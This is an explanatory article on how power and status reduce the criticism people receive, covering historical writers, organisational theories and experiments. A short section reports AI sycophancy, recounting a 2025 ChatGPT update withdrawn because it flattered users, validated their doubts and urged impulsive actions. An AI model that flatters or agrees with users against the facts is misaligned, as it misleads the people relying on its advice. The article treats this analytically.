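# How power and status affect the criticism people receive

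## What power, status and critical feedback mean

People with authority, prestige or wealth may hear less criticism of their work and conduct than other people. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this idea for decades, and political writers held it long before them. The reasoning is that criticising someone who controls your pay is risky, and criticising someone everybody admires can feel presumptuous. It is hard to say whether the idea is true and how large the effect is, partly because "powerful", "criticism" and "less" are all vaguer than they look. The same question now arises about AI assistants, which many people consult for advice and which often agree with their users when they shouldn't.

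### Power, status and wealth

In *Social Hierarchy*, a review of research on rank in organisations, Magee and Galinsky (2008) define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. People have power when they control things that others want or fear, such as pay, promotion, grades or punishment, and those others depend on them more than they depend on the others. Power is therefore always over particular people. A manager who assigns places on a prestigious project gains power from it only over the employees who want a place. Power also shrinks when the other person has alternatives, so an employee with another job offer has less to fear from the boss. A subordinate can also have some power over a supervisor who cannot do without the subordinate's technical knowledge.

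Magee and Galinsky define status as the respect or admiration a person has in the eyes of others. It depends entirely on those others, so an accomplishment that nobody notices adds nothing to it. By contrast, a person can control a budget even if nobody respects them.

Wealth means the money and property a person owns. It can bring power over people who hope for some of it as wages, business or donations, and status where people admire the rich, but it doesn't always bring either. Someone who lives quietly on an inherited fortune, with no staff and no charitable foundation, is rich but has little power over anyone who might criticise them. A scientist whom the whole field reveres has status but no power if they have no budget and sit on no hiring committee. A disliked manager who decides everyone's bonus has power without status, and Magee and Galinsky expect observers to judge such a person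 harshly because the position looks undeserved.

Power and status usually occur together. Organisations entrust budgets to people they respect, and people may come to respect whoever holds the budget. A senior job title tends to bring some of both. Comparing people by job title therefore cannot show whether their colleagues withheld criticism out of fear or admiration, and the remedies differ. Anonymity protects people who are afraid of the person they would criticise, but it does nothing when they sincerely believe that someone so eminent must be right.

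### Critical feedback and where it goes missing

In *The more senior you are, the less feedback you get*, the psychologist Chamorro-Premuzic (2025) defines feedback broadly as information that people receive about their performance, behaviour or actions. Critical feedback is the part that tells people their work, beliefs or conduct are wrong or could be better. Much of what famous people hear is not critical feedback in this sense. A head of government may read abuse from strangers every morning and still not learn from the finance ministry that a spending forecast contains a mistake. Powerful people can therefore attract more hostility than anyone else but receive less criticism that is useful.

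Suppose an analyst notices that the chief executive's sales forecast uses last year's exchange rate. The correction can fail to do its work at four points:

1. The analyst never says it. Researchers call this employee silence when the organisation could have used the information, and they call the opposite voice.
2. The analyst says it too softly. "You might want to glance at the currency assumptions" is true, and easy to miss.
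3. It arrives late or goes to someone else. The analyst tells a colleague over lunch, or tells the chief executive the day after the board has approved the plan.
4. The chief executive hears it, clearly and in time, and disregards it.

Someone with a criticism to make may stay silent, soften it or misdirect it, perhaps because the receiver has taught them to. The receiver may also disregard the criticism they get.

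Small losses at these points multiply. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the corrections owed to a junior employee survive each of the four points, so about 66 per cent get all the way through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For a senior executive, 80 per cent survive each point and about 41 per cent get through. A study that measured only whether people spoke up would find a gap of ten percentage points, when the full gap is about 25. A study can also overstate the difference if it finds a large gap at one point and the receivers make up for it elsewhere, for instance by asking more questions.

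### Flatterers at court

Writers worried about this long before organisational psychology existed. Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay of about 100 AD on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, is addressed to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene. Plutarch observed that flatterers ignore poor and obscure people, gather around great houses and great affairs, and leave when the fortune is lost. He put part of the blame on the person being flattered, since self-love makes us our own first flatterers and others only have to confirm what we already think. He worried most about skilled flatterers who seem frank. They scold a man about his haircut or his badly placed furniture but keep quiet while he neglects his children and squanders his money. King Ptolemy's flatterers would argue with him until midnight over an obscure word, but none of them opposed his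 cruelty. Machiavelli's *The Prince*, from the early sixteenth century, describes a dilemma in chapter 23. A ruler can keep flatterers off only by showing that the truth does not offend him, but if everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him. Machiavelli's solution is for the ruler to pick a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only on what he asks. The ruler should ask them about everything and show anger if he learns that anyone has held back the truth. Machiavelli added that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, which is the fourth kind of loss in the list above.

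Plutarch's point about haircuts is also a warning about measurement. Anyone who merely counted critical remarks would have scored Ptolemy's court as admirably candid.

### What would settle the question

Plutarch repeats a remark by the philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings and rich men learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, he said, but a horse neither knows nor cares who is on its back, and it throws anyone who cannot ride. This comes close to describing the right experiment, in which people of different rank make the same mistake and the correction is unmistakable.

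A modern version might use a budget report in which the researcher has planted an arithmetic error. The researcher tells a randomly chosen half of the readers that a trainee wrote it and the other half that the finance director did. All of them then write comments to the author. Because both groups read the same report, a difference in their comments cannot come from directors writing better reports. Outside the laboratory, that is a serious possibility, because people who rise may well make fewer mistakes and so deserve less criticism.

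The researcher also knows what is wrong with the report, and can therefore check whether each comment names the error, hints at it, or ignores it and discusses something minor, such as the font. Otherwise a gap between the groups would be ambiguous, because readers might be too gentle with the director or too hard on the trainee. Asking readers privately afterwards whether they had noticed anything wrong would separate those who saw the error and kept quiet from those who assumed that a finance director's sums must be right. That assumption is an example of status inference, the term used here for judging work to be better because its author is eminent.

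An obvious weakness of the design is that a finance director who exists only on paper cannot sack anybody, so the experiment may understate the effect of fear in a real office. Studies inside companies involve real power, but the senior and junior people in them rarely commit the same fault, and often nobody knows for certain what the fault was.

### The popular claim and its numbers

Management writers commonly say that people get less and less feedback as they rise. *CEO disease*, an account of the idea from the business school Vlerick, describes leaders in a "feedback vacuum" and credits the description to Goleman, Boyatzis and McKee in 2002. The claim may be right, but the numbers usually cited with it measure other things.

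*It's lonely at the top* (2002) examined ratings of emotional intelligence, meaning skill at handling one's own feelings and other people's. Employees rated themselves on 20 competencies, such as empathy and self-control, and were also rated by colleagues (their managers, peers and subordinates). The study subtracted the colleagues' average rating from the self-rating and compared this gap for 628 people in management jobs and 159 in jobs below that level. The managers' gap was larger on 19 of the 20 competencies. For the group of competencies under "self-awareness", for example, managers rated themselves 0.29 points higher than their colleagues did, while the lower-ranking employees' self-ratings matched their colleagues' ratings almost exactly.

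This shows that senior people's views of themselves match others' views of them less closely, but not that others told them less. The study offers that as one possible explanation and having fewer superiors to hear from as another, but it measured neither. Its breakdown of the gap is slight evidence against the first explanation. On self-awareness, managers rated themselves 0.15 points higher than the lower-ranking group rated themselves, but colleagues rated the managers 0.17 points lower than they rated that group. About half of the difference therefore came from colleagues being harder on the managers, at least on a survey form. The link between job level and the size of the gap was weak in any case, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.18 for the four groups of competencies (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The study left out three quarters of the people in the original database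 because they had not reported their job level. A 1997 study by Church found no link between rank and this kind of gap, although it compared only middle managers with senior ones.

In *What Self-Awareness Really Is (and How to Cultivate It)*, published in *Harvard Business Review*, Eurich (2018) writes that a study of more than 3,600 leaders found that higher-level leaders overvalued their skills on 19 of 20 competencies. Eurich does not name the study in the text, but the details match *It's lonely at the top*, which used 3,627 people for a table of average gaps but only 787 for the comparison by rank. Eurich also repeats the explanation that people fear for their careers if they criticise a powerful leader. This is plausible, but those ratings could not test it.

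CCCC's *CEO disease inoculation and cure*, a blog post by the head of a Christian charities' association, reports that an analysis of 177 studies and 28,000 managers found performance feedback to be less reliable the more senior the person, but it does not identify the analysis. A likely candidate is Conway and Huffcutt's *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (1997), which pooled earlier studies of job ratings and found lower reliability for managers and for complex jobs. If that is the source, the post uses "reliable" in a different sense from the analysis, where reliability means the extent to which raters agree with each other. Conway and Huffcutt put it at 0.50 for supervisors rating the same person, 0.37 for peers and 0.30 for subordinates. Two subordinates may honestly disagree about their boss because they see the boss in different meetings or want different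 things from a boss.

Other versions of the claim concern all kinds of feedback. *How to grow at work when your manager won't give you feedback* (2026) says that people get less feedback as they rise, and attributes this finding to research by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies speaking up at work. The leaders in the article miss guidance and reassurance from above, but a person could lose both while subordinates still criticised them as frankly as before. McKinsey's *Top executives need feedback and here's how they can get it* relies on the experience of an adviser, who finds that senior executives often have no answer when asked who watches them regularly and will tell them unwelcome things. Without junior staff's answers to the same question, we can't tell whether senior executives differ from them.

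### AI assistants and sycophancy

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further by its developer to be useful in conversation. Sycophancy is such a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user when the facts or good judgement call for correction. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if it calls a user's business plan impressive when the plan double-counts revenue. It is not sycophantic to agree with a user who is right, or to correct a user clearly in a friendly tone.

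In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them. Huffington (2026), in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, describes the episode and quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman: "It glazes too much." In May 2025, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One suspected cause is preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highest.

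Huffington, who also draws on Plutarch, compares AI assistants to flatterers at a royal court and concludes that "now we're all royals". Plutarch associated the distortion caused by flattery with great houses, but an assistant that flatters everyone equally would extend it to ordinary people. An assistant that gives in more readily when the user mentions being a surgeon or a chief executive would instead add to whatever advantage or handicap such people already have. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities more easily with a model than with people in an office, because they can submit the same mistaken claim many times and change only the sentence that says who is asking.

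## Theories of why people soften criticism of those above them

An analyst who notices that the chief executive's forecast uses last year's exchange rate may say nothing for fear of the consequences. Analysts may also hint at the error out of courtesy, calculate that agreeing will benefit them more, or assume that the chief executive must have had a reason. Sociologists, linguists and economists have built theories around these motives. All of them predict that senior people will hear less criticism than others do, but they differ on when this gap should be large and what would close it.

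### Dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B wants what A controls more, and less when B can more easily get it elsewhere. Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B.

Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves in and makes friends with A but not with B. B wants to play as much as before, but A now has an alternative. Emerson predicts that B will increasingly say "yes" to A instead of "no", perhaps without either child understanding why. The equivalent prediction for an office is that employees will criticise a manager less when jobs become scarce, even if the manager behaves as before.

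The weaker party, B, can reduce the imbalance by no longer caring about what A offers, finding it elsewhere, or joining forces with other people in B's position. Employees who raise a problem as a group should therefore be franker than any of them would be alone. B can also make A need B more. Emerson thought that people usually do this by giving the stronger party status, which is easy to give and which many receivers value highly. Ingratiation, meaning flattery or agreement that people use to win favour, can therefore make a boss who enjoys the staff's admiration depend on them for it, so it isn't only a symptom of fear.

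Emerson briefly reports two experiments on conformity in groups. People conformed more when they had more invested in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. This supports the theory, although going along with a group isn't the same as softening criticism of a superior. In groups whose membership kept changing, the members with the lowest status conformed a lot, and so did those with the highest. Emerson's explanation is that respected members come to depend on the group for that respect.

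Emerson also noticed that people in a weak position may change their own values so that complying hurts less. An employee who has kept quiet for years about objections to the boss's plans may eventually stop having any. The employee's agreement would then be sincere, even though it began in fear, so a promise of anonymity would no longer bring out criticism.

### Politeness

People also soften criticism of colleagues who have no hold over them. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, set out to explain why speakers of different languages phrase polite remarks in such similar ways. Their theory starts from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Criticism threatens the hearer's face because it implies disapproval. How serious the threat is depends on a sum:

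weight = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

As the weight increases, speakers move down a list of five strategies. The analyst with the exchange rate could choose among these:

1. Say it baldly: "This uses last year's exchange rate."
2. Say it with a show of friendliness: "Nice forecast. Let's just get this year's rate in there."
3. Say it with deference: "Sorry to trouble you, and I may have misread this, but is that last year's rate?"
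4. Hint: "The euro has moved a lot since last year."
5. Say nothing.

As an example with invented scores from 1 to 7, suppose the analyst knows a peer and the boss equally well (distance 2) and the correction is a moderate imposition (3). The peer has almost no power over the analyst (1), so the weight is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the analyst picks one of the first two versions. The boss has a lot of power (6), so the weight is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 and the analyst apologises or hints. The theory ranks the strategies but gives no exact cut-offs between them.

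The weight of a criticism also depends on the size of the fault. With these scores, pointing out a spelling mistake in the boss's forecast (imposition 1) has a weight of 9, and telling the boss that the whole sales strategy is wrong (imposition 7) has a weight of 15. King Ptolemy's flatterers behaved much as this predicts.

Social distance adds to softening separately from power, so a manager who gets to know the staff should hear plainer criticism even while still deciding their pay. Softened criticism can also still be understood. If both people know the convention, a boss who hears "I may have misread this" can tell that the employee is pointing out an error. The criticism is lost when the boss takes the words literally, which is easier to do when the employee is new or comes from a place with different manners.

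Lim finds in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that most objections to the theory concern its claim to hold in every culture. The theory's simple addition of rank to other factors is also doubtful, because it implies that a boss's rank adds as much weight to a remark about spelling as to one about a failed strategy, when rank may matter far more for the second.

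### Incentives

Yes-men can appear even where the boss wants the truth and nobody is afraid or especially polite. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced them to the way firms judge performance when they have no objective measure of it. In the economist Robin Hanson's summary of the model, in the blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can find evidence about it, but that takes effort, which the boss has to reward. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only compare the employee's report with the boss's own rough impression and pay more when the two are close. The employee then has a reason to find out the boss's impression as well as study the design.

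Suppose the subordinate's evidence puts the number at 40, and the subordinate suspects the boss thinks it is 60. The evidence and the boss's view each have an error with variance 100, so each typically misses the truth by about 10. The subordinate's guess about the boss's view has an error with variance 200. The errors are independent, and the subordinate knows nothing else about the number.

The subordinate earns the most by reporting the best available prediction of the boss's view. One clue to that view is the guess, which is 60 with variance 200. Another is the subordinate's own evidence, which is 40 and is relevant because the boss's view is an estimate of the same number. The subordinate's error and the boss's error both add to the difference between the evidence and the boss's view, so the variance of this clue is 100 + 100 = 200. Since the two clues are equally reliable, the best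 prediction is halfway between them, at 50.

The table shows how the report changes with the subordinate's knowledge of the boss's view. The last column gives the error variance left in the boss's estimate after hearing the report, if the boss understands the subordinate's incentives and draws the best possible inference from the report. Without a report, that variance would be 100.

| Error variance of the guess about the boss's view | Report that best matches the boss | Error variance left in the boss's estimate |
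|---|---|---|
| 0 (view known exactly) | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 56 | 90 |
| 200 | 50 | 75 |
| 800 | 44 | 60 |
| Very large (view well hidden) | close to 40 | close to 50 |

When the subordinate knows the boss's view exactly, the report repeats that view and includes none of the subordinate's own evidence. In the middle row, the boss gets half the benefit of honest evidence. A boss who doesn't realize that the subordinate is adjusting the report to match the boss's view does worse, because they mistake a report of 60 for independent confirmation.

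Part of the subordinate's shift from 40 to 50 is reasonable, because the boss's suspected view is weak evidence about the number. An honest subordinate who took it into account would report 45. Someone who saw only the final report could not tell how much of the shift came from learning and how much from trying to please the boss.

A boss in this position should not reveal an opinion until the report is in. Hanson objects that real bosses who have yes-men usually make their opinions plain. He conjectures that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. It may also be that managers can hardly run a department without telling people what they think.

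Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pull towards conformity makes firms centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. A flat salary removes the reason to flatter, but also the reward for finding good evidence. Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms use bureaucratic rules for pay and promotion partly because checking supervisors' decisions directly would create yes-men.

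Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm has to choose between effort and honesty, and show that a well-designed contract can secure both. In the example above, the boss could ask for two numbers, the subordinate's evidence and the subordinate's guess about the boss's view, then calculate the midpoint and pay according to how close it comes to the boss's view. The subordinate would gain nothing by misreporting the evidence, since the calculation already adjusts it toward the guess. However, the arrangement requires employees to write down what they suspect the boss wants to hear, and it is hard to imagine many of them doing so.

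Advisers can also distort their advice without being rewarded for agreeing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants almost the same things, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser recommends a project that looks good over one that is better, because the decision-maker might reject the better one. Both the adviser and the decision-maker may end up worse off. A junior engineer who wants the company to fund something may therefore withhold the best criticism of the boss's favourite design, even without fearing the boss.

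The incentive needs only a judge whose approval brings a reward, and preference training puts an AI model in a similar position.

### Status inference

Fear, courtesy and reward all give people a reason to hide a fault they have seen. In status inference, the person giving criticism sees no fault, or sees one and decides it must be a misunderstanding. That inference can be sensible.

In the example of the budget report with the planted error, suppose that trainees get one line in five wrong and finance directors one in fifty. A careful reader notices every real error but also mistakes one correct line in twenty for an error. In 1,000 lines by trainees, the reader will notice 200 real errors and imagine 40, so 83 per cent of the apparent errors are real. In 1,000 lines by finance directors, the reader will notice 20 real errors and imagine 49, so only 29 per cent are real. When a director's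 line looks wrong, the reader therefore has good grounds for assuming that the director knows something the reader doesn't.

The 20 real errors still go uncorrected. Readers would catch them much more easily if they compared notes. When two readers independently see the same apparent error in a director's line, the chance that it is real rises to 89 per cent. If each privately decides that the director must be right, neither learns that the other was puzzled too. Every error that nobody mentions also helps the director's reputation, so the reader's figure of one in fifty may be too generous to the director.

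In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a subordinate follows an instruction because it contains information, even when their own evidence contradicts it. The model also produces "no-men", who defy instructions because doing so can make them look able when only they know how good their evidence is. A senior person in an organisation that values cleverness might therefore hear more disagreement than the evidence justifies.

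### The ruler's version

Wealthy executives can hire outsiders to check what their staff tell them, but a dictator has trouble finding anyone who isn't afraid. Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that rulers can't use force or money to find out whether their subjects really worship them or only do so on command. His example, from the Roman biographer Suetonius, is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe's dilemma is that the more subjects fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think, and the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

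Romania's communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu is the standard modern example of a ruler misjudging his public support. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting cheers from a crowd that party officials had assembled, but the crowd jeered him. He was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) open *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with this episode, but they find that repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure. Repression makes public support harder to judge, but it also makes the security forces easier to deploy.

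In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both watch a public signal, such as a crowd's reaction. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them more often as repression increases. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which is costly but prevents any challenge. If the ruler doesn't, the opposition decides whether to challenge, and a challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular.

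Suppose that the ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, that the opposition will act if it thinks the chance of unpopularity is above 30 per cent, and that the crowd cheers.

- Under mild repression, an unpopular ruler would get cheers 10 per cent of the time. The cheers raise the chance that the ruler is popular to 87 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1)). The opposition stays at home and the ruler is safe without troops.
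- Under moderate repression, an unpopular ruler would get cheers half the time, and the chance of popularity is only 57 per cent. The opposition will act. If mobilising costs half the value of staying in power, the ruler does better to gamble on the cheers and will fall 43 per cent of the time.
- Under severe repression, an unpopular ruler would get cheers 90 per cent of the time, and they mean almost nothing. By now mobilising might cost only a fifth of the value of power, so the ruler mobilises every time and survives in ignorance.

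A ruler who has heard cheers is therefore worst off somewhere in the middle. Gehlbach and colleagues add that somewhat competitive elections can ease the dilemma, because winning one persuades the opposition that the ruler has support, even if the ruler partly rigged the vote.

Rulers can also cause the problem when they choose their advisers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model the choice between loyalty and competence. An able vizier is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed, and so when to commit treason. A mediocre one is therefore safer to keep. Weak and threatened rulers have the most reason to appoint mediocre advisers. Sonin later explained the argument for newspaper readers in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships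 and Outside Options for Subordinates*, adds that an official whom the next ruler would also hire has less reason to protect the present one, which resembles Emerson's point about alternatives.

The theories about individual critics don't account for the criticism lost through selection. A ruler who has appointed only loyal mediocrities could remove all their fear and still hear little useful criticism, because the people who would have noticed the mistakes are no longer there.

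### Telling the theories apart

The most informative experiment is to hide the critic's name from the person they criticise. Anonymity should make frightened critics franker but have no effect on status inference. It should also weaken the incentive to agree, since the boss can't reward an unsigned report, though the critic may then have little reason to investigate carefully. It should have less effect on politeness, because the critic may still want to spare the boss's feelings even without the risk of a quarrel.

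If status inference is right, people should criticize work more freely when its author's name is hidden. Researchers have tried a version of this by showing or hiding a Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript under peer review. More criticism after that change alone is weak evidence for status inference, because people also don't fear or flatter an author they can't identify. Status inference becomes the likely explanation when hiding the author's name brings out criticism that hiding the critic's name did not.

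Researchers can also test these theories by studying people who have power without status, or status without power. It also matters whether anyone will later learn the right answer. A boss who can check a sales forecast against actual sales can pay for accuracy, which should remove most of the incentive to match the boss's opinion. Employees may still be afraid to disagree, because many bosses dislike an employee who turned out to be right.

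| Explanation | Critic is anonymous | Receiver is revered but has no power | Receiver has power but no respect | Boss can check the answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Franker | Frank | Softened | Still softened |
| Politeness | Somewhat franker | Softened if socially distant | Softened | Still softened |
| Incentives | Franker, but perhaps less careful | Frank | Softened | Mostly frank |
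| Status inference | No change | Softened | Frank | Little change |

Anonymous criticism may stay mild because employees doubt that it is really anonymous, and this can easily be mistaken for status inference. In a team of four, the boss may recognise the author of an unsigned comment from its subject alone, and employees know this, so the anonymous ratings that some companies collect on managers may still be cautious. Anonymity would also make no difference if employees had talked themselves out of their objections over the years, as Emerson suggested, or if the boss had hired people who never had any. Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff would help separate these explanations from status inference, especially if someone other than the boss had assigned the newcomers to the team. If newcomers find the planted error and long-serving staff, promised the same anonymity, do not, the finance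 director's reputation is an unlikely explanation, provided both groups think equally highly of the director.

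## Experiments on people who give criticism

People hold back criticism and bad news from strangers, friends and equals as well as from their bosses. An experiment on rank therefore has to show that they hold back more from someone above them than from anyone else.

### Reluctance without rank

Psychologists call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser introduced the name in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for keeping quiet, such as the messenger's role relative to the recipient, or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

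The effect appears even when the two people never meet. Levine, Frank and a colleague (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards carrying good or bad news for the addressee on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the good-news cards, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, examined why people are reluctant to share bad news. Students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 309 students in the analysis rated their reluctance to share the mark at 5.4 on average if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Those who feared distressing the friend were much more reluctant. Fear of blame was only slightly related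 to reluctance, and worry about the friend's opinion of them did not predict it after Dibble controlled for the other two fears. The importance of each motive could easily be different if the person asking were the student's boss.

In *“Just Letting You Know...” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested another explanation, that people don't realise how much others want to hear about their mistakes. In a pilot study, researchers with smeared lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces handed out surveys on a university campus. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, four told the researcher about it. Most of the others said they hadn't wanted to seem rude or embarrass the researcher. Only 3 per cent of the explanations mentioned that speaking up might have helped.

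In the first full experiment, 721 people imagined office situations in which either they or a colleague made a mistake without realising it. Those who imagined making the mistake rated their wish to hear about it at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while those who imagined watching a colleague make it guessed the colleague's wish at 6.2. The averages were 7.6 and 5.3 for serious faults, such as repeated errors in reports, and 7.8 and 7.0 for minor ones, such as a sweat-stained shirt. The gap was about the same for strangers as for close friends.

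In the second experiment, people recalled real incidents. Those who had kept quiet about someone's mistake rated that person's wish to know at 4.4, while those who had spoken up rated it at 6.0. People who had not been told about a mistake of their own rated their wish to know at 7.0. Some of those who kept quiet may have come up with their low estimate afterwards to excuse their silence.

Abi-Esber and colleagues found that people underestimate others' wish for feedback most when the fault is serious. They did not vary the receiver's rank, but the result may matter for senior people, whose mistakes tend to have larger consequences. A chief executive could miss out on more criticism than a clerk for this reason alone.

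People who do speak up also soften what they say. In *Performance-Feedback*, Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026) had online participants in Britain grade short essays from 1 to 5 and comment on them. Evaluators who knew the writer would read their comments were about as positive about essays they had graded 2 as evaluators commenting in confidence were about essays they had graded 3. The writers allowed for this kindness and generally revised their expectations in the right direction after reading the comments, though not far enough.

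### A Nobel laureate's name on the manuscript

The most informative experiment on status used a finance paper with two real authors. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, describe what happened when a journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. (Smith and Inoua also helped to write the study.)

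The researchers divided the reviewers at random into five groups. In three of them the invitation named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to take part. Those reviewers saw a name, if there was one, only on the manuscript itself. They wrote 313 of the 534 reports that the journal received, and made these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
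|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers were almost three times as likely to recommend rejecting the paper when they thought it was Inoua's as when they thought it was Smith's. This difference would matter a lot to an author, because the journal eventually publishes 93 per cent of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round.

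The name also affected answers to narrower questions. About a fifth of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the paper's conclusions, compared with just over a third of those who saw no name and nearly three fifths of those who saw Smith's.

In the other two groups, the invitation also named the author. Among researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody, and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder than those who found out later. They recommended rejection 52 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the 48 per cent for the anonymous version. Reviewers who agreed knowing it was Smith's recommended rejection only 19 per cent of the time. So when reviewers know the author's name from the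 start, being eminent seems to help an author more than being little known does harm.

Fear and flattery explain this poorly, because Smith never learned who the reviewers were and so could not punish a harsh report or reward a kind one. The gap remained even though the reviewers were anonymous, and they rejected the paper roughly twice as often when the author's name was hidden as when Smith's was shown. Reviewers would produce this pattern if they inferred the paper's quality from its author's status. Huber and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that reviewers who knew of Smith's earlier work assumed this paper was good as well, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish it.

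Reviewers probably assumed that the editor could see their names, so some may also have worried about looking foolish to the editor if they rejected a laureate's work. Less established researchers would presumably worry about this more, but the effect of the authors' names on the recommendations did not depend on how many citations the reviewer had.

The experiment covered one paper in one field, and the reviewers knew they were in a study of peer review, though not its design. Inoua also has darker skin than Smith, so racial prejudice may have contributed to the difference in how reviewers treated the two. It would not explain why the paper did so much better with Smith's name than with no name. A bigger limitation is that the paper had no planted error, so the recommendations can't show whether reviewers were too gentle with Smith or too harsh without his name.

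### Whether a famous name is evidence

Thinking better of a paper because a Nobel laureate wrote it can be as sensible as trusting a finance director's sums. Suppose that 20 per cent of ordinary submissions and 60 per cent of laureates' submissions deserve publication (the figures are invented). After reading a paper by an ordinary author, a reviewer goes from 20 per cent confidence that it deserves publication to 50 per cent. If the same reviewer found the same merits in a laureate's paper, their confidence should rise from 60 per cent to 86 per cent.

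But the editor also knows who wrote the paper, and wants the reviewer's help in judging its content. If the editor takes the 86 per cent as a verdict on the text alone and then makes the same allowance for the laureate's reputation, the editor's confidence rises to 97 per cent because the reputation has been counted twice. The same thing can happen in a company when a manager approves a plan partly because the finance director wrote it, and the board then treats the manager's approval as an independent check.

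An author's name should also matter less for questions that readers can answer from the paper itself. Readers can largely judge from the paper whether the data support the conclusions, although someone who finds the argument hard to follow may still reasonably give a laureate the benefit of the doubt.

Huber and colleagues summarise a similar comparison in medicine by Okike and colleagues (2016), who made up a manuscript, listed two prominent researchers as its authors and sent it to 256 reviewers. Half of the reviewers could see the names. In the 119 reports that came back, reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend acceptance and rated the same methods more highly. No group saw an obscure author's name, so part of the difference may have come from seeing any name at all.

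Card and DellaVigna (2020) concluded, seemingly in contrast, that reviewers and editors hold prolific authors to a higher standard. They matched submissions to four leading economics journals with the papers' later citations, and found that papers by prominent authors gathered substantially more citations than other papers. After surveying economists, they rejected the explanation that prominent authors attract more citations for work of the same quality. The two findings could both be right if a prominent author's name raises reviewers' opinion of a paper, but by less than the later citations would justify. Prominent economists would then receive less criticism than unknown ones would for the same paper, but still more than the paper deserves.

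### Agreeing with whoever decides the pay

In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) ran a laboratory experiment in Lyon in which ordinary students had power over other students' pay but no special prestige. This was the opposite of Smith's situation, since he was eminent but had no power over his reviewers. The study involved 500 students across all its variations.

Every student first rated four things from 1 to 100: a painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposal for a carbon tax and a proposal to give legal status to illegal immigrants. The researchers then put them in groups of one boss and three subordinates. Each subordinate answered two general-knowledge questions. The boss could look at the subordinates' scores and at their opinions on one of the four topics, and had to give 10 points to one subordinate and 5 to each of the others. The boss earned 12 points whatever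 happened. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a relationship.

Before the boss looked, the subordinates learned the boss's opinion on the topic and could privately change their own. When the two opinions had originally differed, the subordinate moved towards the boss's in 56.6 per cent of cases. The extra 5 points at stake were worth about 28 cents.

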